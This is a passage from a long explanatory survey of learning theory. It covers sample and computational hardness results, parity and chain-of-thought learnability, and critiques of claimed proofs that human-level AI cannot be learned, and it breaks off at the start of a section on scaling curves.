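A different argument starts from the number of input variables, D. Suppose the learner must estimate a smooth function of D variables from n noisy measurements. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best achievable mean squared error, for the hardest function of a given smoothness, shrinks at the rate

n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

Here s is roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated. Theorists call this a minimax rate because it is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

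The formula comes from balancing two errors in a method that divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length h and fits a simple curve in each. Treating the function as simple within a cube gives a squared error of about h^(2s). Each cube contains about n × h^D measurements, so noise adds an error of about 1/(n × h^D). The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2s+D)), and the error is then n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

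Reaching a squared error of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(1 + D/(2s)) measurements. For ε = 0.01 and constant factors of 1, the formula gives the following counts.

| Variables D | Measurements if s = 1 | Measurements if s = D/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10^102 | 10,000 |

With s fixed, the amount of data required grows exponentially with D. Network size also grows exponentially with D in a construction by Dmitry Yarotsky, cited by Bartlett and colleagues, that approximates such functions to accuracy ε using about (1/ε)^(D/s) parameters, times a logarithmic factor.

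A small color photograph has more than 100,000 pixel values, but nearly all combinations of values look like static. If real photographs lie close to a surface with only k independent directions of variation, methods that adapt to the surface achieve the rate with k in place of D. This removes most of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because k = 10 with s = 1 still requires 10^12 measurements. The exponent also falls to its D = 1 value if the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. Enough smoothness can have the same effect, as the last column of the table shows. The minimax rate therefore rules out a learner that can learn every moderately smooth function of many variables, but no person can do that either.

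### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, so its own choices determine what data it gets. In the worst case, the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, suppose a lock has 20 steps with 10 options at each, and opens only if all 20 choices are right. Each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so a learner needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average.

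A learner may need exponentially many samples even in problems that seem easy. Gellért Weisz and co-authors proved this in 2020 for problems where the best achievable value of each action is a weighted sum of known features and only the weights are unknown. In 2021, Yuanhao Wang and co-authors showed that it remains true when the best action is always better than the next best by a fixed margin. Their result assumes that the learner cannot choose its starting state. If the learner has a simulator that can start from any state, a polynomial number of samples is enough under the same margin condition.

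Other assumptions remove the need for exponentially many attempts. Polynomially many are enough if the environment has few distinct states, or if it has many but the rewards and the effects of each action on the state are linear functions of known features. On the lock, a learner would need at most 200 attempts if it received a signal after each correct choice, and only one if it saw a single demonstration.

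A good starting point helps language models most. If a lock requires 20 correct choices in a row, a pretrained model that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.9 opens it in about 12 percent of attempts, which gives the model plenty of successes to learn from. At probability 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the compression argument to reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. They started from a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters and used between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems in each of four fields. Only the change to the model counts toward the description length, and they made that change very small. The guaranteed accuracy on new problems was 9 to 51 percent above the original model's and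 within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. This does not contradict the exponential lower bounds, which concern learners that start without a pretrained model's knowledge.

### Where data remain the limit

With rare events, the world can resemble the one in the lower-bound proof. A model with an average error of 1 percent may be wrong every time on a type of input that makes up 1 percent of cases. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure. A learner can sometimes predict rare events without seeing them by reasoning from common ones, as engineers do when they calculate the load at which a bridge would collapse. This works only if known mechanisms produce the rare event.

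A learner has to observe or look up facts that follow no pattern, such as telephone numbers, though greater intelligence may help it find someone who will reveal them. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and some random. As they compressed the models further, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the ones with a pattern.

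New domains also require new data. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues fail when the problems change, unless someone supplies labeled examples from the new domain. By the standard inequality, 10,000 such examples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 1 percentage point, and 100 are enough to estimate it to within 12.

Those examples take longer to collect when feedback is slow. A computer can check thousands of program outputs in a second, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Running many trials at once helps when they are independent. But if each result determines the next experiment and takes a year to arrive, 20 rounds take 20 years however fast the computer is, and the learner can finish sooner only by using fewer rounds.

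## Is learning from data computationally hard even when the data suffice?

Examples can completely determine a rule that is still very hard to find. Suppose each input is a list of a thousand bits, and its label is 1 when an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten bits out of a thousand. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 90 examples almost always leave only the right one. But a computer that checked a billion choices a second would need about 8 million years to try them all.

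A proof that some kind of rule is hard to learn usually rests on an unproved assumption, and it covers only certain learners. A hardness result for "proper" learning covers learners that must output a rule of a prescribed kind, such as a network of a given size, so it doesn't show that prediction itself is hard. A hardness result for "improper" learning does show this, because it covers learners that may output any program that makes predictions in polynomial time.

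### Training a three-node network

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum reaches a threshold. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of examples is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find fitting weights and thresholds for every data set that has them, even for a network this small.

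The proof is a reduction from Set-Splitting, the problem of deciding whether a set of items can be split into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. For three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the reduction produces these examples.

| Input | Label | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | the origin |
| 100, 010, 001 | − | items 1, 2 and 3 |
| 110 | + | subset {1, 2} |
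| 011 | + | subset {2, 3} |

Each hidden node draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs. Six extra examples, which use three more inputs, force all the positive examples onto the same side of both boundaries as the origin. Each negative example must then lie on the other side of at least one boundary. An item goes in the first group if its negative example lies beyond the first boundary, and in the second group otherwise. If items 1 and 2 were both in the first group, 100 and 010 would lie beyond the first boundary, and so would their sum, 110, which is impossible because 110 is a positive example. So weights that fit the examples always give a valid split, and Blum and Rivest show that a valid split also gives weights that fit.

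This result applies to a network of fixed form, and the difficulty can disappear when the form changes. In one variant, the output node indicates whether the outputs of the two hidden nodes differ. Training that network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single node can fit any data the network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the node needs 4,950 additional inputs for these products.

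Modern practice also avoids the problem by using large networks, which can fit even random labels.

### Giving the learner more freedom

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains how a learner can benefit from a different form of answer. Consider rules such as

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f),

with three terms joined by "or". Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules if it must output a rule of the same form, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

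The same rule can be written as a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause takes one entry from each term, so the list begins (a or c or e) and (a or c or f), and has eight clauses. A learner that may output a list of clauses can start with every possible clause of up to three entries, about 1.3 million for 100 inputs, and delete each one that is false on some positive example. It never deletes a clause of the true rule, because those are true on every positive example. The remaining list therefore fits all the training data.

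This freedom requires more data. For an error of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence, the standard guarantee requires about 33,000 examples when the learner chooses among three-term rules, and about 90 million when it chooses among lists of clauses. The second number still grows polynomially with the number of inputs, so the method counts as efficient.

### Learning to break a code

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) describes problems that remain hard whatever form the learner uses to express the rule it learns. The argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it efficiently. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a labeled example of the decryption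 rule. If she could learn the rule from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

The decryption rule is also short, because the key holder runs it on an ordinary computer. So the examples are enough to determine it in principle, and only the computation is hard. Kearns and Valiant refined such rules until they fit into simple classes, including logical formulas and threshold networks with a constant number of layers. They assume that number-theoretic problems such as inverting the RSA cipher or factoring certain large numbers are intractable. Under any of these assumptions, no efficient learner can predict every rule in these classes even slightly better than guessing, whatever form its output takes.

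*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that hardness results for reasonable classes need an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find a small circuit that fits the examples, because checking a circuit against them is quick. Ideally P ≠ NP would also be enough, but cryptographic proofs assume average-case hardness. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) obtains lower bounds from NP-hardness by also considering how many examples the learner uses, and Shuichi Hirahara has a related theorem on learning short programs.

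Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, considers even simpler rules, which depend on only a few of their binary inputs. If a rule depends on 20 out of a million inputs, about 70 million examples are enough for an error of 1 percent. The best known method that works for every distribution of inputs tries all of the roughly 4 × 10^101 possible sets of 20 inputs.

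Vardi proves that for rules with about log N relevant inputs, no learner can do much better than this as N grows, even if it may output any program. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, takes exponential time in its general form, which lacks the special structure used in some of the newest encryption standards. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all decision trees with up to N leaves, although practitioners routinely train decision trees on real data.

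### Parity with clean labels

The rule at the start of this section is a parity, meaning that its label records whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is unusual because one method learns it easily while a much more widely used one fails completely. Here are four examples with four bits each.

| Example | Bits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 |
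| C | 0011 | 0 |
| D | 0111 | 0 |

Adding two examples bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another correct example. C plus D is 0100 with label 0, so bit 2 is not in the subset. A then shows that bit 1 is in it, B shows that bit 3 is, and C shows that bit 4 is. This method is Gaussian elimination, the usual way of solving linear equations. For n bits, slightly more than n random examples are almost always enough, and the number of steps grows as n^3. With 100 bits, that is about a million steps, although there are 2^100 possible subsets. The thousand-bit problem takes about a billion steps.

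Wrong labels ruin this method, because each error spreads through the sums. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, a set of 100 examples is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, and if 25 percent are wrong, about once in 3 trillion. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) introduced an algorithm that handles noise, but it takes only slightly less than exponential time.

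### Parity from averages

Most learning algorithms look for features that tend to go with a label across many examples, rather than combining individual examples in this way. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) formalizes this approach using statistical queries. Each query names a yes/no property of a labeled example, such as "bits 3 and 7 are equal and the label is 1", and the reply is the probability that a random example has the property, accurate to within a tolerance α. Any learner that works from such replies can be adapted to work with noisy labels. Kearns found that nearly every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned efficiently from statistical queries, but he proved that parity cannot.

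The proof needs no unproved assumption, because it limits what information the learner gets, not how fast it computes. The result also holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. The proof relies on the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of random inputs. A guess with 49 of 50 hidden bits right therefore predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so the learner cannot tell that it is close.

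If labels are written as +1 and −1, the answer to a query is the sum of a part that does not depend on the hidden subset and the correlation between the hidden parity and some function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1/4. So at most 1/(4α²) subsets can change the answer by more than α. For every other subset, the first part alone is an accurate enough reply, and it gives no information about the subset.

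With α = 0.001, each query can test at most 250,000 subsets. For 100 bits, a 50% chance of finding a randomly chosen subset takes about 2.5 × 10^24 queries, whereas Gaussian elimination needs little more than 100 examples.

### What gradient descent can learn

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. An average over many examples is much like a statistical query, so gradient descent should have difficulty learning parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved this for gradients averaged over all possible inputs, with a little random noise added at each step. For large n, a network of polynomial size cannot learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. The noise can be exponentially small, because the contributions of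 different inputs almost cancel.

Parities of smaller subsets are easier to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of as many as 30. All of them could learn the task within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. The error stayed near 50 percent for most of the training and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving steadily toward the right bits. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of bits n, with an exponent proportional to the subset size k. That is close to the best a statistical-query learner can do, which is about n^k queries, or 10^30 for ten bits out of a thousand. The exponent was higher on larger problems.

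Abbe and Sandon also proved that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of rules from examples, a network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately using stochastic gradient descent with one example at a time. Parity is one such family. This result is compatible with their first one, despite seeming to contradict it, because averaging over many examples loses details that a single example keeps.

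But the theorem needs a very unusual starting network. Its designer sets the initial weights so that the training updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, using the weights as memory. The designer doesn't need to know which rule the network will learn, and one starting network can cover every family that is learnable within a fixed polynomial limit. Nobody trains networks this way, and starting from random weights gives no such guarantee. Still, given the theorem, a skeptic who wants to prove that deep learning cannot learn something must either show that no efficient algorithm can learn it or use some restriction on the starting weights, the noise or the batch size.

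### Showing the steps

A more practical way to make parity learnable is to include intermediate results in the training data. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) did this for parities of half the input bits. With 32 input bits, the hidden subset has 16, and the training examples listed the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on until the final answer, 15 values in all.

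Each value depends on only two earlier ones, so to find the rule for a step, the learner has to consider at most 1,035 pairs, and the right pair predicts the result perfectly. Without the steps, it has to search among about 600 million subsets, and a nearly right subset predicts the result no better than any other wrong one. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task with steps in a polynomial number of updates, while full gradient descent without steps needs exponentially many. In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, learned the 32-bit task easily with steps but had learned nothing without them after more than 2 million updates.

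After training, the network must rely on its own intermediate results, so errors can build up. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the 15 steps fails once in a thousand times, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5 percent of the time.

The result extends to every function computable in polynomial time, because a circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function and the training data can list each gate's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. Eran Malach made a similar argument in 2023 for models that write one token at a time, and concluded that their power comes largely from the written steps rather than from a particular architecture. His construction used a separate predictor for each step.

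*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) showed that one predictor is enough, and that it can be a single neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of everything written so far, writes a 0 or a 1, and repeats. Because it uses the same weights each time, two connections in the circuit would interfere if they spanned the same distance in the text. The construction therefore spaces the important steps so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. For example, the distances between steps at positions 1, 2, 5 and 7 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

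Learning is easy from complete traces, because every written bit is a labeled example for the same neuron. Each example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can solve these inequalities efficiently. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these neurons from the final answers alone. Magen and colleagues also trained a single neuron of a slightly different type on an image-recognition network's internal values for 4,000 pictures, and it agreed with the network on 99.5 percent of new pictures.

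Real explanations are less complete than these traces, and people write them in different ways. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) found that traces from several sources can still make noisy parity tractable. In general, though, a mixture of sources can make learning hard again if lattice assumptions like Vardi's hold.

Other recent work studies transformers, the architecture of current language models. Kim and Suzuki showed that written steps help transformers learn parities of hidden subsets, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favorable guarantee for the parity of all the input bits. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a training schedule that removes the written steps in stages, until the network's layers do the same work internally. *Learn Your Own Thoughts*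 (2026) supplies no labeled steps. Its training starts with the parity of a few bits and adds more bits in phases, and the model forms its own intermediate tokens, which it can build on in the next phase. This method still requires someone to provide the easier problems in the right order.

### Which real problems are hard in this way?

Code-breaking matches the hard constructions exactly. If the cipher is secure, a network of any size trained on pairs of encrypted and original text should learn nothing useful. Training on the intermediate steps of decryption would help, but only the key holder can produce them, and a full record of them would reveal the key. Predicting the next output of a good random-number generator is hard for the same reason. People cannot learn these tasks from examples either.

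Long calculations resemble parity when the training data contain only the answers. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment with eight-digit addition in which a model answered correctly about 35 percent of the time without intermediate steps and more than 99 percent of the time with them. The missing steps are easy to supply here, because textbooks, program logs and worked solutions contain many of them, and a stronger model can write more.

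Scientific data could also contain a hidden parity-like rule. If a disease appeared only with an exact combination of ten gene variants, and no smaller combination changed the risk, a learner would face the same kind of search. If each variant instead raised the risk slightly, the learner could find the variants one at a time.

Ordinary language and images are mostly of this second kind. Even one preceding word helps predict the next, and more context helps further, so gradient descent can make progress from the start. Zhao points out that the hard cryptographic examples are encrypted random messages, which have none of the smoothness or reusable parts of natural data. The hardness theorems do not show that natural data are hard to learn from, though nobody has proved that they are always easy.

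Learning is least certain to succeed on problems that no one has solved, because there are no written steps to learn from. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, a learner may get no useful signal, as with the 20-step lock. It can make progress if easier versions of the problem lead toward the hard one, or if it has already learned methods that solve parts of it.

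## Has anyone proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

No one has proved that human behavior is hard to learn from data. The best-known attempt is the Ingenia theorem, which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They present it as a proof that building a human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, and conclude that AI companies are wrong to call such a system inevitable. The theorem shows only that a very general learning problem is hard.

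### AI-by-Learning

The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a person might show in it, both written as bit strings. The examples come from a distribution D.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's job easier than it is in reality. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers also assume that cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm that behaves as people do must exist. They reason that if the problem is hard even under these conditions, the real one must be at least as hard.

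The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of size at most K for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for a random situation s from D. Here n is the length of a situation in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains the behaviors that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The learning method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

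This is a very weak requirement. Suppose a quarter of all behaviors count as human-like in every situation, n is 100, and both δ(n) and ε(n) equal 1/n. The algorithm then has to be right 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice, and the learning method may fail in 99 attempts out of 100.

However, K and D are inputs to the problem, just as a formula is the input to SAT. A method solves AI-by-Learning only if it works for every K and every D that a computer can efficiently sample.

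### Hirahara's theorem

The hardness comes from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a question that had been open for three decades. Van Rooij and colleagues use a version of the result that they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is an n-bit input x with a one-bit label y, and we know in advance that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k predicts every label, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
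2. Every program M of size at most k is almost useless, so Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the advantage over a coin toss in the second case is at most 1/2^100. Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard under randomized reductions, even though they differ so much. So no efficient algorithm can do it unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

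The proof uses examples with passwords hidden in them. It starts from a formula that joins letters with "and" and "or", such as (a and b) or (a and c and d). Each letter stands for a person, and the formula determines which groups of people can recover a secret together. Finding the smallest such group, even approximately, is NP-hard for large formulas.

To make an example, the construction picks a random secret bit as the label and splits it into one share per person. It locks each share with that person's password, a long random string that stays the same across examples. The locked shares together form the input. A program that contains the passwords of a and b can unlock their shares and work out the label. If each password has a million bits, this program needs a little over two million. If the formula were (a and b and c and d), a program would need all four passwords, or about four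 million bits. A program with room for only two could only guess the label. So anyone who could tell whether a short program predicts the labels could also tell whether a small group can recover the secret.

### The reduction

Suppose there were an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show that it could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows.

1. Treat each input x as a situation and its label y as the human behavior, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviors and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
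2. Run the learning method on examples from D to get an algorithm A.
3. Test A on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the most accurate algorithm.
5. Answer "case 1" if that algorithm clearly beats chance, and "case 2" if it does not.

In case 1 a good program exists, so the method will eventually find one that beats chance. Suppose it does so in only 1 percent of runs, and the program it finds is right 51 percent of the time. With 460 runs, the chance of at least one success is 99 percent, and about 215,000 test examples per run are enough to recognize a success. In case 2 no program of the permitted size has a noticeable advantage over chance, so a program could pass the test only by luck.

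All of this takes polynomial time, so an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would give an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's theorem rules out such an algorithm under the usual assumption.

### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They expect existing systems, however impressive they look, to be wrong in exponentially many situations, and believe sufficiently rigorous tests will expose the difference. They conclude the same about single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. In their view, building a mind piece by piece would not help either, because an efficient way to make the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole.

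They also write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time or data. But NP-hardness by itself rules out only polynomial-time methods, and a slower method could still take far less than exponential time.

They also argue that current AI systems are "decoys" that mislead scientists who treat them as models of the mind. They coin the word "makeism" for the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it, and say that the theorem undermines this belief because nobody can build cognition in practice. They still want psychologists to use ideas from computer science, by defining a capacity such as planning as a computational problem, checking whether any efficient algorithm could solve it, and revising the theory if none could.

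The case against makeism does not depend on the theorem. Different algorithms can produce the same behavior, as several sorting methods produce the same sorted list, so even a perfect imitation of a person might work differently inside. Van Rooij and Guest also argue elsewhere that prediction is not explanation. A release from Radboud University gives the example of tide tables, which let people predict high and low water long before they understood what causes tides.

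### Guerzhoy's objections

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the paper it criticizes uses D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behavior when the paper introduces the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. The first step of the reduction takes a learning method for human behavior and feeds it Hirahara's password puzzles. But a method could work well on human behavior and fail on the puzzles, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

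The same proof would also show that easy tasks are intractable. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by content, and neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The proof does not change if we replace "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels". Guerzhoy also gives an example that is clearly easy, learning to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would apply to this too, because it uses no facts about the task.

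Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables per clause, which would make it easy to solve. Human behavior is likewise one particular distribution among all those that AI-by-Learning covers, and it is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

This undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Having to succeed on every distribution makes the engineer's problem much harder, even though perfect data and a low bar for success make it easier.

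People cannot learn Hirahara's puzzles from examples either, so if general intelligence meant being able to learn anything, people would not be generally intelligent.

### The limit on program size

The size limit K creates another difficulty. In both cases of Hirahara's puzzles, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. As Hirahara notes, Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the examples. Writing down the rule takes about one bit per input bit, or 125 kilobytes for an input of a million bits. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a shorter program would also work.

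On these puzzles, an engineer who could store a program slightly longer than a single input could predict every label. Van Rooij and colleagues discuss engineers who raise the size limit by buying more memory, but here that would remove the difficulty. Their informal description of case 2, that no program beats chance, leaves out the size limit.

Without the limit, the problem becomes improper learning. Hirahara calls the NP-hardness of improper learning an open question and explains why it is hard to settle with current techniques. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) proves NP-hardness results for PAC learning, but the proofs need one extra assumption from cryptography and another about the length of logical proofs.

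Standard cryptographic assumptions already imply that improper learning is hard in general, so the remaining valid claim of the Ingenia theorem is that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable behavior from samples. Guerzhoy accepts this and notes that it has been well known since Valiant's work in 1984.

### Can people run any algorithm?

One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behavior contains the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Records of human behavior might then include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, and some of those algorithms are hard to learn.

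Such cases certainly exist. One example is encrypting messages by hand with a good modern cipher and a secret key. Guerzhoy doubts that this makes the proof work. People need paper for long calculations, and if the data include what they wrote down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Leaving out these written steps on purpose makes the problem artificial. It is also unclear whether people run arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly run well-known ones, and the training data may already contain code for those.

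What the situation includes also matters. If it includes the key and the instructions, the AI only has to follow instructions, a single skill that it can use for many algorithms. If it leaves out the key, the AI will fail, but so would any person, so the failure does not put the AI below human level.

The low bar for success in AI-by-Learning is another problem for this repair. Suppose each situation has two possible behaviors, one of them right, and the right one is impossible to learn in 99 percent of situations. An algorithm that tosses a coin in those situations and gets the other 1 percent right succeeds 50.5 percent of the time. This beats chance by a fixed amount, so it meets the formal standard. The repair therefore works only if almost all human behavior is unlearnable. But written text is human behavior too, and language models predict it far better than chance, which is hard to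 reconcile with the paper's claim that existing systems fail to meet even this standard.

A stricter standard would avoid this problem, but Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof needs a precise definition of "human-like", because a mathematical reduction cannot involve an undefined distribution. If the definition required predicting exactly what a given person will do, people would not meet it either.

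A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems still allow a learner to suit a particular problem, as convolutional networks suit photographs. The proof would therefore have to show that no learner's bias suits human behavior well enough, not just that a blind search for a human-like program takes too long. Guerzhoy grants that we may never find a good bias for general intelligence, but nobody has proved that we can't.

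*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of arguments. It finds that even those that can be stated formally are "far from admitting proof", usually because cognitive science is not developed enough to supply the definitions or because worst-case results do not establish what happens in the average case.

### Replies to the objections

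Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy. The closest thing to a reply is the point that the proof allows only distributions a computer can efficiently sample, which Guerzhoy attributes to both their paper and a social media post by van Rooij. He answers that this restriction excludes too little. It still permits behaviors generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, and nobody has shown that people behave like that.

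In September 2026 van Rooij restated the framework behind the argument, in which cognitive functions are a subset of the tractable functions. This is reasonable, but it does not imply that cognition is easy to learn. For example, the labels in Hirahara's puzzles are easy to compute with the passwords, but it is hard to find a short program for them.

But a hardness result for learning all tractable functions does not apply to every subset of them. The brightness rule, for example, is tractable and easy to learn. The Ingenia theorem would apply to cognition only if cognitive functions included enough of the hard ones, and the restated framework gives no reason to think they do.

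Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. But a forecast that engineers will succeed requires evidence about the one distribution that matters. The argument van Rooij and colleagues make against inevitability assumes that it requires a method that provably works on every distribution.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

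Another supposed proof relies on undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can correctly answer every question in certain families, even with unlimited time. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (2025), by a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News called ICBTheory, summarizes an argument called the Infinite Choice Barrier. Its central claim is that for every computable decision rule π and every ε > 0, there is a problem x on which π's loss compared with the best answer is at least ε.

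The proof uses Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what programs do, such as always printing 0. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof applies this theorem to the property of being within ε of the best answer on every problem, and its conclusion is that no program has this property.

This does not follow. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it always prints 0, but a program that always prints 0 is easy to write. Rice's theorem also applies only when at least one program has the property, so the argument has to assume that such a program exists, which is what it is meant to disprove.

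The weaker claim that no program can solve every problem is true. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But people cannot do this either, so it does not show that a machine must fail at the things people can do. The Ingenia argument has the same flaw, because it also draws that conclusion from failure on some problem.

The argument has two further parts. The first is that most real-world problems are incompressible. Most random strings are incompressible, but language models can compress ordinary text to a small fraction of its length. The second concerns quantities with such extreme outliers that their averages never converge, however much data one collects. A learner can still estimate the median of such a quantity, and people face the same outliers.

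## Do scaling curves show that intelligence is intractable?

A scaling curve is a fitted relation between a language model's loss, or prediction error, and the compute, data or parameters its developers use. The known curves are smooth but shallow, so each further gain takes many times the resources of the last one. Some critics conclude from this that reliable human-level AI is unaffordable. Unlike the Ingenia theorem, their argument rests on measurements of real systems. But the measurements cover only one family of training methods, and loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

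### The price of a lower loss

The usual formula is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss per token after training with that much compute. No predictor could get below L∞, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not know which name a novelist will pick for a character. The other term is the excess loss, which shrinks as compute grows, and the scaling exponent α determines how quickly. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

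| Scaling exponent α | Compute to halve the excess loss | Compute to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | about 5 million times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10^10 times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

The random error in an opinion poll shrinks with an exponent of 0.5, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. In their data, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. By the paper's fitted curves, halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters.

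### The argument from diminishing returns

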